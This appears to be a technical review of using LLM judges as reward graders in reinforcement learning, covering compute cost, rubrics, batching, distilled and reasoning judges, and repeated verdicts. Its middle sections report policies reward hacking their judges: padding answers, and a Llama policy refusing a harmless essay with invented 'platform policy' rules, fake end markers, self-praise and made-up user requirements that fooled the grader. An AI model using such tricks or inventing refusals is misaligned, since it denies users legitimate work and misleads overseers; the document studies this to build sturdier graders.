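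The length of training may matter most. Plesner and colleagues trained for 100 steps on medical questions, or 96,000 rollouts, and for about 50 steps on legal and financial ones. The medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B lasted about 475 steps and used ten times as many rollouts. The researchers tested the policies from those runs on HealthBench, a public set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

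| Training step | Score under GPT-4o-mini | Score under GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

After 50 steps (about 100,000 rollouts), the two policies were level. After 100 steps they were 1.1 points apart, well within the range of losses that Plesner and colleagues found for low-cost judges. The gap reached 3.9 points only after the policy trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, had started to decline. A short experiment could therefore have made GPT-4o-mini look good enough.

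This also suggests stopping training early, which takes less compute than using a stronger judge. At step 200, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini had made 77% of the improvement that the other policy had made by step 450. But the training reward was still rising, so the developer needs another signal for when to stop, such as occasional checks by a reference judge or the self-internalization gap, which is computed from the policy's own probabilities.

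Accuracy tests before training can also miss a judge that will fail, because they use answers from a policy that has not yet adapted to the judge. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on 20 or 40 medical questions with fixed answers. On the hard questions, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had the same F1 score, 0.76 (F1 combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserved passes it finds). Yet the 8-billion-parameter policy ended at 34 points under Gemma and at 8 under Qwen3 8B, the judge that failed worst. Accuracy was useful for ranking the judges that worked. When the researchers left out Qwen3 8B, it accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores that was linked to the choice of judge. When they included Qwen3 8B and looked only at the 8-billion-parameter policy, no single measure of agreement accounted for more than about 10%.

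Average agreement can also make a usable judge look bad. If the judge makes the same mistake on every rollout in a group, the update doesn't change, because GRPO only compares the rollouts with one another. Plesner and colleagues note that F1 doesn't account for this comparison or for the weights of the criteria.

A strong judge does not guarantee a good result either. On financial questions, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference on 90% of criteria, among the highest of the eight judges tested. But the policy trained with it scored 38, while the policies trained with six of the other seven judges scored 45 or 46. By the end of training, 96% of that policy's answers hit the length limit, up from 9% at the start. Answers grew longer under every judge in the legal and financial runs, and Plesner and colleagues could not tell whether the extra text was useful or just a way to collect more points.

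Both experiments also graded fairly short answers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges against human labels on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of programming agents averaging 49,400 tokens. They measured balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50. GPT-OSS-120B scored close to GPT-5.4 on the reports (88.9 against 91.4) but far below it on the programming records (77.1 against 89.4). A low-cost judge that works well on medical questions may therefore be too weak to grade an agent that works through many steps.

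### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a perfect judge can only apply the rubric it is given. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, three reference judges compared answers from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the same model before training. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the earlier model's answers on 78.4% when not given it. Training had made the answers better at meeting the criteria but worse in the judges' assessment without the rubric.

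On their scale of 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a safety warning. Less than 9% rewarded it for being free of errors or unwanted content, so adding material was usually worth the risk of adding mistakes. The researchers note that they observed this pattern but did not test its cause, for example by changing the weights and training again.

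Compared with training under GPT-4o-mini, training under the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, still cut the fall in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four-fifths in science. Paying for a frontier model would probably have prevented little of the remaining fall, because GPT-OSS-120B already agreed with human experts about as well as the frontier models did.

Adding criteria may be a better use of compute than switching to a stronger judge. Adding three criteria that penalize false, irrelevant or padded content to a rubric of 26 would raise the number of verdicts by 12%. Compute could rise by more than that, because a judge that is good enough for the original criteria may not be good enough for the new ones. Checking that an answer contains no false statements takes more knowledge than checking that it mentions a particular drug.

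### Grading several criteria in one request

After choosing a judge and rubric, a developer can still reduce the compute needed to grade each rollout. The simplest way is to put several criteria into one request.

Grading several criteria in one request loses little accuracy for short answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, all the judges graded every criterion of a rubric in a single request. When they graded medical criteria one at a time instead, their agreement with the human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. In the test by Plesner and colleagues, Opus gave the same verdict on 95.5% of criteria whether it graded three per request with little reasoning or one per request with more reasoning. Some of the disagreement is probably random, since Opus does not always repeat its own verdicts.

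Batching criteria is riskier for long rollouts. Peng and colleagues tested six judges with different numbers of criteria per request. On research reports, accuracy changed only slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. On programming records, every judge lost accuracy, often ten points or more, once a request held four or five criteria. The evidence for each criterion in these records is scattered over many tool calls and edits, and the judge has to find all of it in one pass.

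Unfortunately, batching saves the most on these rollouts. Checking ten criteria one at a time on a record of 49,400 tokens means reading 494,000 tokens, while checking five per request reduces that to about 99,000. Caching avoids the trade-off because the judge can reuse its processed version of the record and still consider each criterion separately. This works only if the server has enough memory to keep that version until the last of the ten requests arrives, and a paid service may still charge something for reused tokens.

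The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the batch size, and changing it adds almost no compute. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that told judges to pass a criterion only if the rollout met it explicitly and completely. On programming records, this raised GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8, but lowered the stronger judge Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. These tests used only about 170 programming criteria, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but a developer should try a few prompts before moving to a larger judge. A strict prompt also targets the most common mistakes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which were passing half-met criteria and crediting unstated claims.

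### Grading only some of the criteria

A judge could also check only a random sample of the criteria on each rollout. Checking 4 criteria out of 12 reduces the number of verdicts by two-thirds. The loss in accuracy depends on whether the rollouts in a group share the same sample.

Suppose all 12 criteria have equal weight. Answer A meets seven of them, and answer B meets five of those seven and no others. If the judge draws a separate sample of four criteria for each answer, B gets the higher score 16% of the time, and the two tie 28% of the time. If the judge checks the same four criteria on both, B can never score higher. A wins 58% of the time, and they tie the other 42%. Sharing the sample takes no extra compute and removes the updates that favor the worse answer. However, it produces more ties, and a group in which all rollouts tie gives the policy no training signal.

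Drawing a new sample of criteria at every training step is sometimes called rubric dropout. Over many steps, each criterion counts in proportion to its weight, which keeps the policy from ignoring any of them for long. For the same reason, rubric dropout is unlikely to do much against exploitation, because wording that fools the judge on one criterion still raises the average reward. Random sampling saves compute but doesn't remove the judge's systematic errors.

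Permanently removing a criterion changes what the policy learns, and the effect may not show on familiar data. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to check factual claims by breaking them into smaller questions. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied much of the reward and used more compute than any other part of training. Under the paper's reward definitions, a rollout with three questions can need 13 verdicts: one on whether the answers together lead to the right conclusion, three that repeat this test with a different answer left out each time, and nine on three properties of each question.

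The researchers then removed one reward at a time:

| Reward removed | Verdicts saved, out of 13 | Accuracy lost on nine familiar datasets | Accuracy lost on two unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of each question | 9 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Tests with one answer left out | 3 | 0.1 points | 4.8 points |
| Test with all the answers | 1 | 0.1 points | 3.9 points |

The leave-one-out tests look like wasted compute on the familiar datasets, but on the two unfamiliar ones, removing them did more harm than removing either of the other rewards. Removing the reward that uses the most compute did the least harm on those two, although two datasets are little evidence for ranking the three rewards. A developer who wants to trim a rubric should therefore test the result on material unlike the training data.

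Roy Dipta and colleagues saved more compute by using fewer prompts. They cut a pool of about 17,000 claims to 5,464 by choosing claims that differed from one another and adding some with long evidence. This reduces both the judge's and the policy's compute by about two-thirds in each pass over the data, so grading's share of the total stays roughly the same. Choosing the claims at random gave lower accuracy, particularly on unfamiliar datasets.

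### Using a smaller judge

A developer can also fine-tune a small model to imitate a large judge, which is called distillation. The small judge then needs less compute for every verdict, but its training has to pay for itself. If training it takes D GPU-hours, and the large and small judges take g₁ and g₂ GPU-hours per rollout, the developer breaks even after

D ÷ (g₁ − g₂) rollouts

When the original judge is already efficient, it can take a very large number of runs before distillation saves more compute than it uses. Grading a whole run with Gemma 4 26B took about 14 H100-hours, while each reasoning judge that Liu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned took at least 800 A100-hours to train. Even if one H100 does the work of three A100s, that training compute would be enough to grade about 19 runs with Gemma. A simpler judge would take less training, but a developer who plans only a few runs would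 still do better to look for an existing efficient model. Distillation makes more sense when each rollout needs many verdicts from a large model, as in *DECOMPOSERL*, or when the alternative is a paid service at over $10,000 per run.

Small judges also vary more across tasks. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1 on research reports, only 3.3 points below GPT-5.4, but 71.6 on programming records, 17.8 points below. Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than guessing on the reports. A distilled judge is trained on answers collected before the policy has adapted to it, so the developer should test it again on rollouts from late in training. A short pilot run is also worthwhile, because Qwen3 8B's failure as a judge became visible only after a policy had trained on its judgments.

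## Paying for judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes hundreds or thousands of tokens before each verdict, so it uses more compute than a reward model of the same size. Training experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning changes what a policy learns to exploit but does not stop the policy from exploiting the judge.

### What the writing costs

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) compares both kinds of grader on solutions to competition maths problems. The one-pass verifier, a reward model trained to score right solutions above wrong ones, had 1.5 billion parameters, while the reasoning verifier, Heimdall, had 32 billion. Heimdall used 76 times as many arithmetic operations to grade 32 solutions once each. Its larger size accounts for a factor of about 21, and its extra tokens account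 for the remaining factor of about 3.6.

The gap in GPU time was much wider. On one H100, the one-pass verifier graded 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 3,424 seconds to grade all 32 twice, or roughly 1,000 times as long per verdict. Generating text is slow, which accounts for most of the difference between 76 and 1,000.

How much a judge writes depends heavily on its training. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, compared three reasoning judges that read two programs and choose the better one. One pass over their test set took 786 verdicts on a single A100:

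| Judge | Parameters | Tokens per verdict | Time per pass | GPU time per verdict | Problems with a correct program chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JURIST | 1.7 billion | 1,200 | 7 minutes | 0.5 seconds | 84.4% |
| RM-R1 | 7 billion | 4,000 | 18 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained as a judge | 1.7 billion | 5,700 | 42 minutes | 3.2 seconds | 79.9% |

The untrained judge generated the most text and made the least accurate choices. It also took more than twice as long as RM-R1, a model four times its size.

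### A small reasoning judge against a larger one without reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues followed the design that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used for reward models. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge, which gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9, and trained Qwen3 models to predict those scores. The judges without reasoning had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and learned to output only the score, so each verdict took little more than one forward pass. The reasoning judges had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning rewarded them for getting close to its score.

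That last stage mainly reduced malformed verdicts, such as those that repeat endlessly, from 5–10% of outputs to under 1%. This also saves compute, because a verdict that never stops uses the full allowance of 4,096 tokens. If every malformed verdict had run that long, together they would have added 200 to 400 tokens to the average verdict.

The researchers then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the training judge and the reference judge scored the policies on 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

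Before training, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning looked slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but the order reversed in training. Their initial agreement with the reference judge was 87.8 and 85.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Policies eventually earned almost the maximum score from either kind of judge. But the reference judge's scores for every policy trained without a reasoning judge rose for a while and then fell sharply. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, as Gao and colleagues had found for reward models, but even 14 billion parameters did not prevent the fall. Penalizing distance from the starting policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

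Policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving, as scored by the reference judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The smaller judge may even have needed less arithmetic. Suppose that both judges read 2,000 tokens per answer and the reasoning judge writes another 1,000. At two operations per parameter per token, the 14-billion-parameter judge needs 56 trillion operations per verdict and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge needs 24 trillion. The reasoning judge probably still took more GPU time, because models write tokens more slowly than they read them. Liu, Yu and colleagues limited their reasoning judges to 8 billion parameters because of the compute required.

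### What made the reasoning judges different

Not every form of reasoning helped. Policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak than those trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but they still declined afterward. Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode, with no training as a judge, soon gave high scores to policies that had improved only a little according to the reference judge.

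The researchers also varied how they trained the judges and what they gave them to read:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference before policy training | Policies' score under the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained by imitation and reinforcement | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
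| 8 billion, reasoning, trained by imitation and reinforcement | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, trained by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

The rubrics were meant to provide the benefit of reasoning without the compute needed to reason before every score. The reference judge wrote one list of evaluation points per prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter judge read that list before scoring. All rollouts for a prompt can share the list, so writing it adds little compute. With the list, this judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it declined like the others.

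Skipping the imitation stage also ruined the result, although it lowered the smaller judge's agreement by less than one point. A developer who chose among these six judges by their agreement on fixed answers would have picked one that failed in training.

### How long the judge should reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by having the reference judge write its explanations at low, medium and high effort, and training an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate each. The trained judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average, and their agreement with the reference judge was 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively.

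On fixed answers, moving from low to medium effort uses 157 more tokens and adds 6.1 points, while moving from medium to high uses another 781 tokens and adds only 3.3. In policy training, however, high effort still made a clear difference. Policies trained with the low-effort judge suffered most from exploitation, and those trained with the medium-effort judge did better but on average fell short of those trained with the high-effort judge. The low-effort judge also had fewer training examples, about 125,000 against 165,000, which may partly explain its weakness.

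For a judge that reads 2,000 tokens, going from low to high effort multiplies the tokens written by 23 but raises total operations by only 46%. The increase in GPU time is probably between the two.

Longer reasoning helps little when the judge lacks the right tool. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to write and run short programs while grading. In one of their examples, a prompt asked for a letter in all capitals that used O at least 40 times. An ordinary Qwen3-8B, counting in its written reasoning, found 23 Os in an answer that had 58 and chose the wrong answer. The trained judge counted correctly with a few lines of code.

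Giving Qwen3-8B access to code barely changed its accuracy at comparing two answers on a benchmark of tasks with checkable results. It scored 65.7% with code and 65.5% without. After reinforcement learning, a judge built on the same model reached 75.7%. Xu and colleagues also report that this judge ran faster than the text-only judges they timed, because they had selected training examples with short reasoning and few tool calls. They have not yet used it to train a policy.

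### The refusals that fooled the reference judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers behind the high reference scores and found that the policy had learned to refuse. In one example from step 1,100, the prompt asked for 350 words on which habits to change to succeed. The Llama policy, trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, declined, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker and a note praising the refusal as correct. Finally, it made up rules against writing essays, personal development plans and texts of a set length, which covered exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers saw the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

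The reference judge treated the invented policy as real. In its written reasoning, it described the essay as "disallowed" and the refusal as correct, and it gave the answer a score of 9. The grading prompt already included an instruction to treat text crafted to win a high score as very poor quality. The researchers added rules against this trick and changed the prompt's structure and format, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

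The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 in the researchers' main comparison. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, so the trick transfers better from some starting models than from others.

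Both kinds of judge were exploited, by the definition used so far. Policies trained without a reasoning judge found tricks that the reference judge rejected, and the Llama policy found one that the reference judge accepted. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that an effective judge needs to learn from the reference judge's reasoning. But the reference judge labelled the training data, supplied the reasoning to imitate and graded the policies. A judge that imitates it closely may also copy its weaknesses, and a policy trained against the copy can find tricks that work on the original. This explanation also fits the failure of the judges trained without imitation.

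"More robust" can therefore mean that a judge's scores stay close to the reference judge's as the policy changes, and the larger reasoning judges were more robust in this sense. It can also mean that the scores stay close to what users want, and a model that refuses to write a harmless essay fails that test completely. The result on reasoning effort has the same limitation, because the reference judge again decided which policies were stronger.

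For a developer who monitors training with a reference judge, the undetected exploit is more dangerous. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, the reference score falls, so the developer can see that something is wrong. With the reasoning judge, both scores rise, and checking with GPT-4.1 as well might only have added to the developer's false confidence. A simple program that counts refusals would have caught this exploit with almost no compute, but only if someone had thought to look for refusals. The sudden acceleration after step 700 was a reason to read the answers.

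The same gpt-oss-120b resisted exploitation better as the training judge in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where exploitation showed no upward trend. There it judged each answer on about 26 specific criteria, few of which a refusal would have met. Here it gave one overall score, which leaves room to argue that a refusal is the ideal answer. Judging each criterion separately might therefore protect a reasoning judge better than longer reasoning does. The rubric experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues do not settle this, because their judge did not reason and still gave a single score after reading the rubric points.

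### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Judges are usually more accurate when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter judge was 75.7% accurate when comparing answers and 70.3% accurate when scoring them separately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 74.8% and 61.9%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues use comparisons in GRPO by setting each rollout's reward to the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats. A group of 8 rollouts has 28 pairs, so the judge reads 56 answers instead of the 8 it would read if it scored each rollout separately. A group of 16 requires 120 comparisons instead of 16 separate scores.

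Training with comparisons took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. The policy's compute should have stayed about the same, so the judge's compute must have grown at least fivefold. That is more than the 3.5-fold rise in the number of verdicts, because the judge has more to read for each comparison and may need more reasoning.

The extra compute did not remove the exploit. The researchers trained a Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned about each comparison, and the reference judge again rated the policy highly. On Arena-Hard-V2, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both. The policy put fake end-of-file markers and repeated self-praise in its answers. It also added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met and the other answer might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements.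 This works especially well on a judge that compares answers, because it makes the other answer look worse as well as making the policy's look better.

A knockout tournament reduces the number of comparisons needed to pick a single winner from n answers to n − 1, or 7 for a group of 8. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses this format to choose among answers from a model that has finished training, and notes that a strong answer can be eliminated early if it meets another strong one. In training, a single knockout also gives coarse rewards, because half the answers lose in the first round and are not ranked against each other.

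*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) applies repeated tournaments to training on long, open-ended answers. It used 21 judge calls per prompt, consistent with three knockouts of seven matches each, while comparing every pair took 28. Training took 67.8 hours instead of 88.6, and the final score was 6 points higher. Judging probably took up most of the run, since running time fell by almost the same proportion as the number of calls (23.5% against 25%). The final score came from a judge's verdicts, so the gain could include some exploitation. The method also still needs far more calls than the 8 required to score each answer separately.

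### One-pass and reasoning verifiers on the same budget

Liu, Yu and colleagues compared judges over the same number of training steps but did not equalize compute. The comparisons at equal compute come from test-time studies, where a fixed model writes several solutions to a problem and a verifier helps select one. No policy learns from the verifier's verdicts in these studies, so the results show how well a verifier selects solutions for a given amount of compute, but not how well it resists a policy that adapts to it.

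Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared reasoning verification with a simple majority vote, which spends the whole budget on more solutions and picks the most common final answer. With S solutions, V verifications of each and λ as the length of a verification relative to a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV)

Singhi and colleagues used a trained verifier that could write twice as many tokens as a solution, so they counted each check as twice the compute of writing the solution. Checking a solution 32 times therefore took 64 times as much compute as writing it. Earlier comparisons had left out this compute, which made verification look efficient. With it included, reasoning verification needed 8 times the compute to match majority voting, which picks the most common answer, on high-school competition maths. Beating majority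 voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times the compute. Verification helped most on the hardest problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong.

That experiment used a majority vote, which needs no verifier, so it doesn't show whether a one-pass verifier would do better than a reasoning one. Montgomery and colleagues tested this by comparing the two verifiers described earlier on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Scoring 32 solutions with the one-pass verifier added 2% to the operations needed to write them, while scoring them with Heimdall added more than 150%.

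Choosing the one-pass verifier's highest-scoring solution out of 32 gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, against 66.6% for a majority vote without the verifier. Combining the two raised accuracy to 69.1%. The combined method averages the verifier's scores for all solutions with the same final answer and penalizes rare answers. The one-pass verifier therefore has to be combined with the vote, because it occasionally gives a wrong solution a very high score.

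Montgomery and colleagues gave Heimdall the same protection and compared the two methods at equal total compute. With two Heimdall verdicts per solution, the one-pass method scored higher at every budget below 22.5 minutes of H100 time per problem, and Heimdall scored higher above that. The one-pass method's lead was 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes but only 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. Each additional solution helps less, so on a large budget it becomes worthwhile to check the existing ones more carefully. The crossover point depends on the model that writes the solutions and on the size of both verifiers.

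A one-pass verifier can also match a reasoning judge without a vote. In tests by Qin and colleagues, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model selected a correct program for 56.9% of problems, averaged over programs from four models. RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge that wrote up to eight comparisons per problem, reached 56.5%. Qin and colleagues' own reasoning judge did better, at 58.0%. In one check, making that judge choose without writing its reasoning lowered its accuracy from 84.7% to 83.2%, a difference of two problems out of 131.

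These results do not carry over directly to training. At test time, compute saved on verification can be used to generate more solutions, which usually improves the vote. In training, it would go to more updates against the same grader. The policies that Liu, Yu and colleagues trained without a reasoning judge were already getting worse by the end, so longer training would probably have done further harm. Many open-ended tasks also have no short final answer, so they can't use the vote that the one-pass verifier needed. A developer who chooses a one-pass grader for such tasks should plan to stop training early and either leave the saved compute unused or use it to check the policy's answers.

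## Asking the same judge several times

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same judge can score the same rollout 6 on one attempt and 8 on the next. Averaging several verdicts reduces this variation without a new judge or extra training. However, it multiplies the grading compute and doesn't reduce errors that the judge repeats on every attempt.

### What each extra verdict buys

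Suppose a rollout deserves 6 out of 10, and a judge's scores for it average 6.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's *bias* on this rollout is 0.2, and its *variance* is the standard deviation squared, which is also 1. If the developer averages m independent verdicts, then

expected squared error = bias² + variance ÷ m

The table compares this judge with one that has the same variance but a bias of 1.5.

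| Verdicts averaged | Error with a bias of 0.2 | Error with a bias of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 3.25 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 2.50 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 2.31 |
| No limit | 0.04 | 2.25 |

Sixteen verdicts take the same amount of compute in both cases, but they remove 90% of the error in one and 29% in the other. If grading took 18% of the run's compute with one verdict, the whole run takes 3.7 times as much compute with sixteen.

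When verdicts are pass-or-fail, taking a majority vote makes the judge's more common verdict even more common. If a judge passes a certain wrong answer on 20% of attempts, a majority vote of five passes it only 6% of the time. If the judge passes it on 70% of attempts, a vote of five passes it 84% of the time, and a vote of fifteen passes it 95% of the time. Using the share of passes as the reward avoids this, because the expected reward in the second case stays at 0.7 for any number of verdicts.

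### Measured gains and the effect of ties

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had judges compare pairs of attempts at command-line tasks, where one attempt had succeeded, and pairs of robot videos, where one robot had got further. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four answers to each of 1,753 prompts and checked whether the best answer got the highest score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own grading principles before scoring.

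| Judge | Test | Accuracy with one verdict | Accuracy with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores from token probabilities | Command-line tasks | 74.7% | 77.5% (16 verdicts) |
| GPT-5.5, whole-number scores | Command-line tasks | 74.9% | 79.1% (16) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, scores from token probabilities | Robot videos | 81.5% | 87.4% (8) |
| GPT-5.4, whole-number scores | Best of four answers | 71.7% | 81.5% (8) |
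| GPT-5.4 mini, whole-number scores | Best of four answers | 64.8% | 79.2% (8) |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Average of several benchmarks | 67.9% | 71.0% (32) |

Most of the gain comes from the first several verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM already reached 70.6% with eight verdicts, and Lail and Markham's judges achieved most of their improvement with three.

The largest gains in the table probably overstate what repetition would do for training, because these tests count a tie as a mistake. In GRPO a tie does little harm, since tied rollouts get the same advantage. GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of the prompts with one verdict and 4.5% with eight. If each tie was between the best answer and one other, breaking ties at random would have made its accuracy about 82% with one verdict and 84% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. The same correction shrinks GPT-5.5's gain on the command-line tasks from 4.2 points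 to 1.2.

DeepSeek-GRM's gain also depends on which single-verdict score is used as the baseline. The 67.9% score comes from one randomly sampled verdict. When the judge always chose its most likely next word, a single verdict scored 69.9%, and 32 verdicts beat that by only 1.1 points. Liu, Wang and colleagues raised the score further by training a second model to recognize bad verdicts and averaging only the better half. With this filter, eight verdicts scored 72.0%, more than 32 did without it.

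Repetition is most attractive with a small judge. In Lail and Markham's tests, eight verdicts from GPT-5.4 mini cost 1.2 times as much as one from GPT-5.4. When the prompt included a sentence on what to look for, such as correct reasoning in mathematics, eight verdicts from the small judge reached 81.5%, level with eight from GPT-5.4 at about a quarter of the price. The added sentence costs almost nothing, and it improved GPT-5.4's result with a single verdict by 3.0 points. Eight verdicts cost five times as much as one, rather than eight, because the provider charged only once for reading the prompt. These ratios again compare prices, which only roughly track compute.

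### Stable verdicts and correct verdicts

How many repeats a verdict needs depends heavily on the question. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The table shows how many verdicts a vote needed to match the majority of all 50.

| Questions | Verdicts for a 90% match | Verdicts for a 95% match |
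|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 on which the judges rarely changed their verdict | 1 | 3 |
| 15 on which they often did | 15 | More than 50 |

These numbers measure how quickly a judge's verdict settles, but a settled verdict can still be wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the majority favored answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first, but GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have favored its own style. Either way, adding more votes would only make the majority more likely to reflect that preference. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so judges may need fewer repeats when the answers differ more in quality.

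Making the judge always choose its most likely next word reduces the variation without extra compute. It cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But it does not make the verdicts more accurate. A false pass that used to appear on some attempts may now appear on all or none of them, depending on the answer's wording, so a random error can become systematic.

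### Reading the score from token probabilities

Just before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "4" a probability of 40% and "5" a probability of 60%. An ordinary verdict is one or the other, but the developer can read the probabilities and compute the average directly:

0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6

If a judge writes nothing before its score, averaging the possible scores weighted by their probabilities gives the same result that repeated sampling would approach, so repeating the same request adds nothing. A reasoning judge's score also depends on which reasoning it happened to write. The probabilities remove only the randomness in the final token, so repeats can still average over different lines of reasoning.

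The method adds almost no compute, but its measured benefit again depends on how ties are handled. In the command-line tests by Kwok and colleagues, one probability-based verdict was about as accurate as sixteen whole-number verdicts from the same judge. After sixteen verdicts, the whole-number scores still tied on 5.5% of pairs, and breaking those ties at random would have made the whole-number scores as accurate as sixteen probability-based verdicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues found a small benefit with an ordinary LLM judge. Eight verdicts raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 67.6% with plain voting and to 68.1% with probabilities.

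The probabilities sometimes contain information that whole numbers omit. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini compare the same two database queries 100 times. The queries came from two AI agents, one of which had checked its query properly, while the other had tested its query against an altered copy of the database.

| Scoring method | Right | Tied | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
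| Probabilities over 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Probabilities over 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right verdicts, so both probability methods did better than chance. But they also replaced harmless ties with wrong verdicts, which can matter in training. When all rollouts in a group are equally good, whole-number scores often tie, and GRPO then makes no update. Probability-based scores nearly always differ slightly, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns those small differences into full-sized advantages. Averaging more verdicts doesn't help such a group, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation together. A developer can avoid the problem by rounding the scores or by skipping groups whose scores vary no more than repeated verdicts on a single rollout.

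Some providers do not reveal their models' token probabilities. To work around this, Kwok and colleagues passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities instead. With one verdict per pair of attempts, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own scores. But Gemini has to read both attempts again, and breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have given about the same accuracy without the extra computation.

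### Repeating only where verdicts vary

The easiest way to save compute is to stop a vote once the outcome is certain. In a vote of five, three matching verdicts decide the result. A judge that gives the same pass-or-fail verdict on 90% of attempts needs 3.3 verdicts on average, and one that is evenly split needs 4.1. Stopping early never changes the result, but collecting verdicts one after another takes longer than requesting them together.

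A developer can also collect fewer verdicts on answers that are easy to judge and more on difficult ones. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) first collect a few verdicts on each answer to estimate how much its scores vary. They then collect each further verdict on the answer with the highest estimated variance divided by the number of verdicts it already has. In the long run, each answer's share of the verdicts is proportional to its variance.

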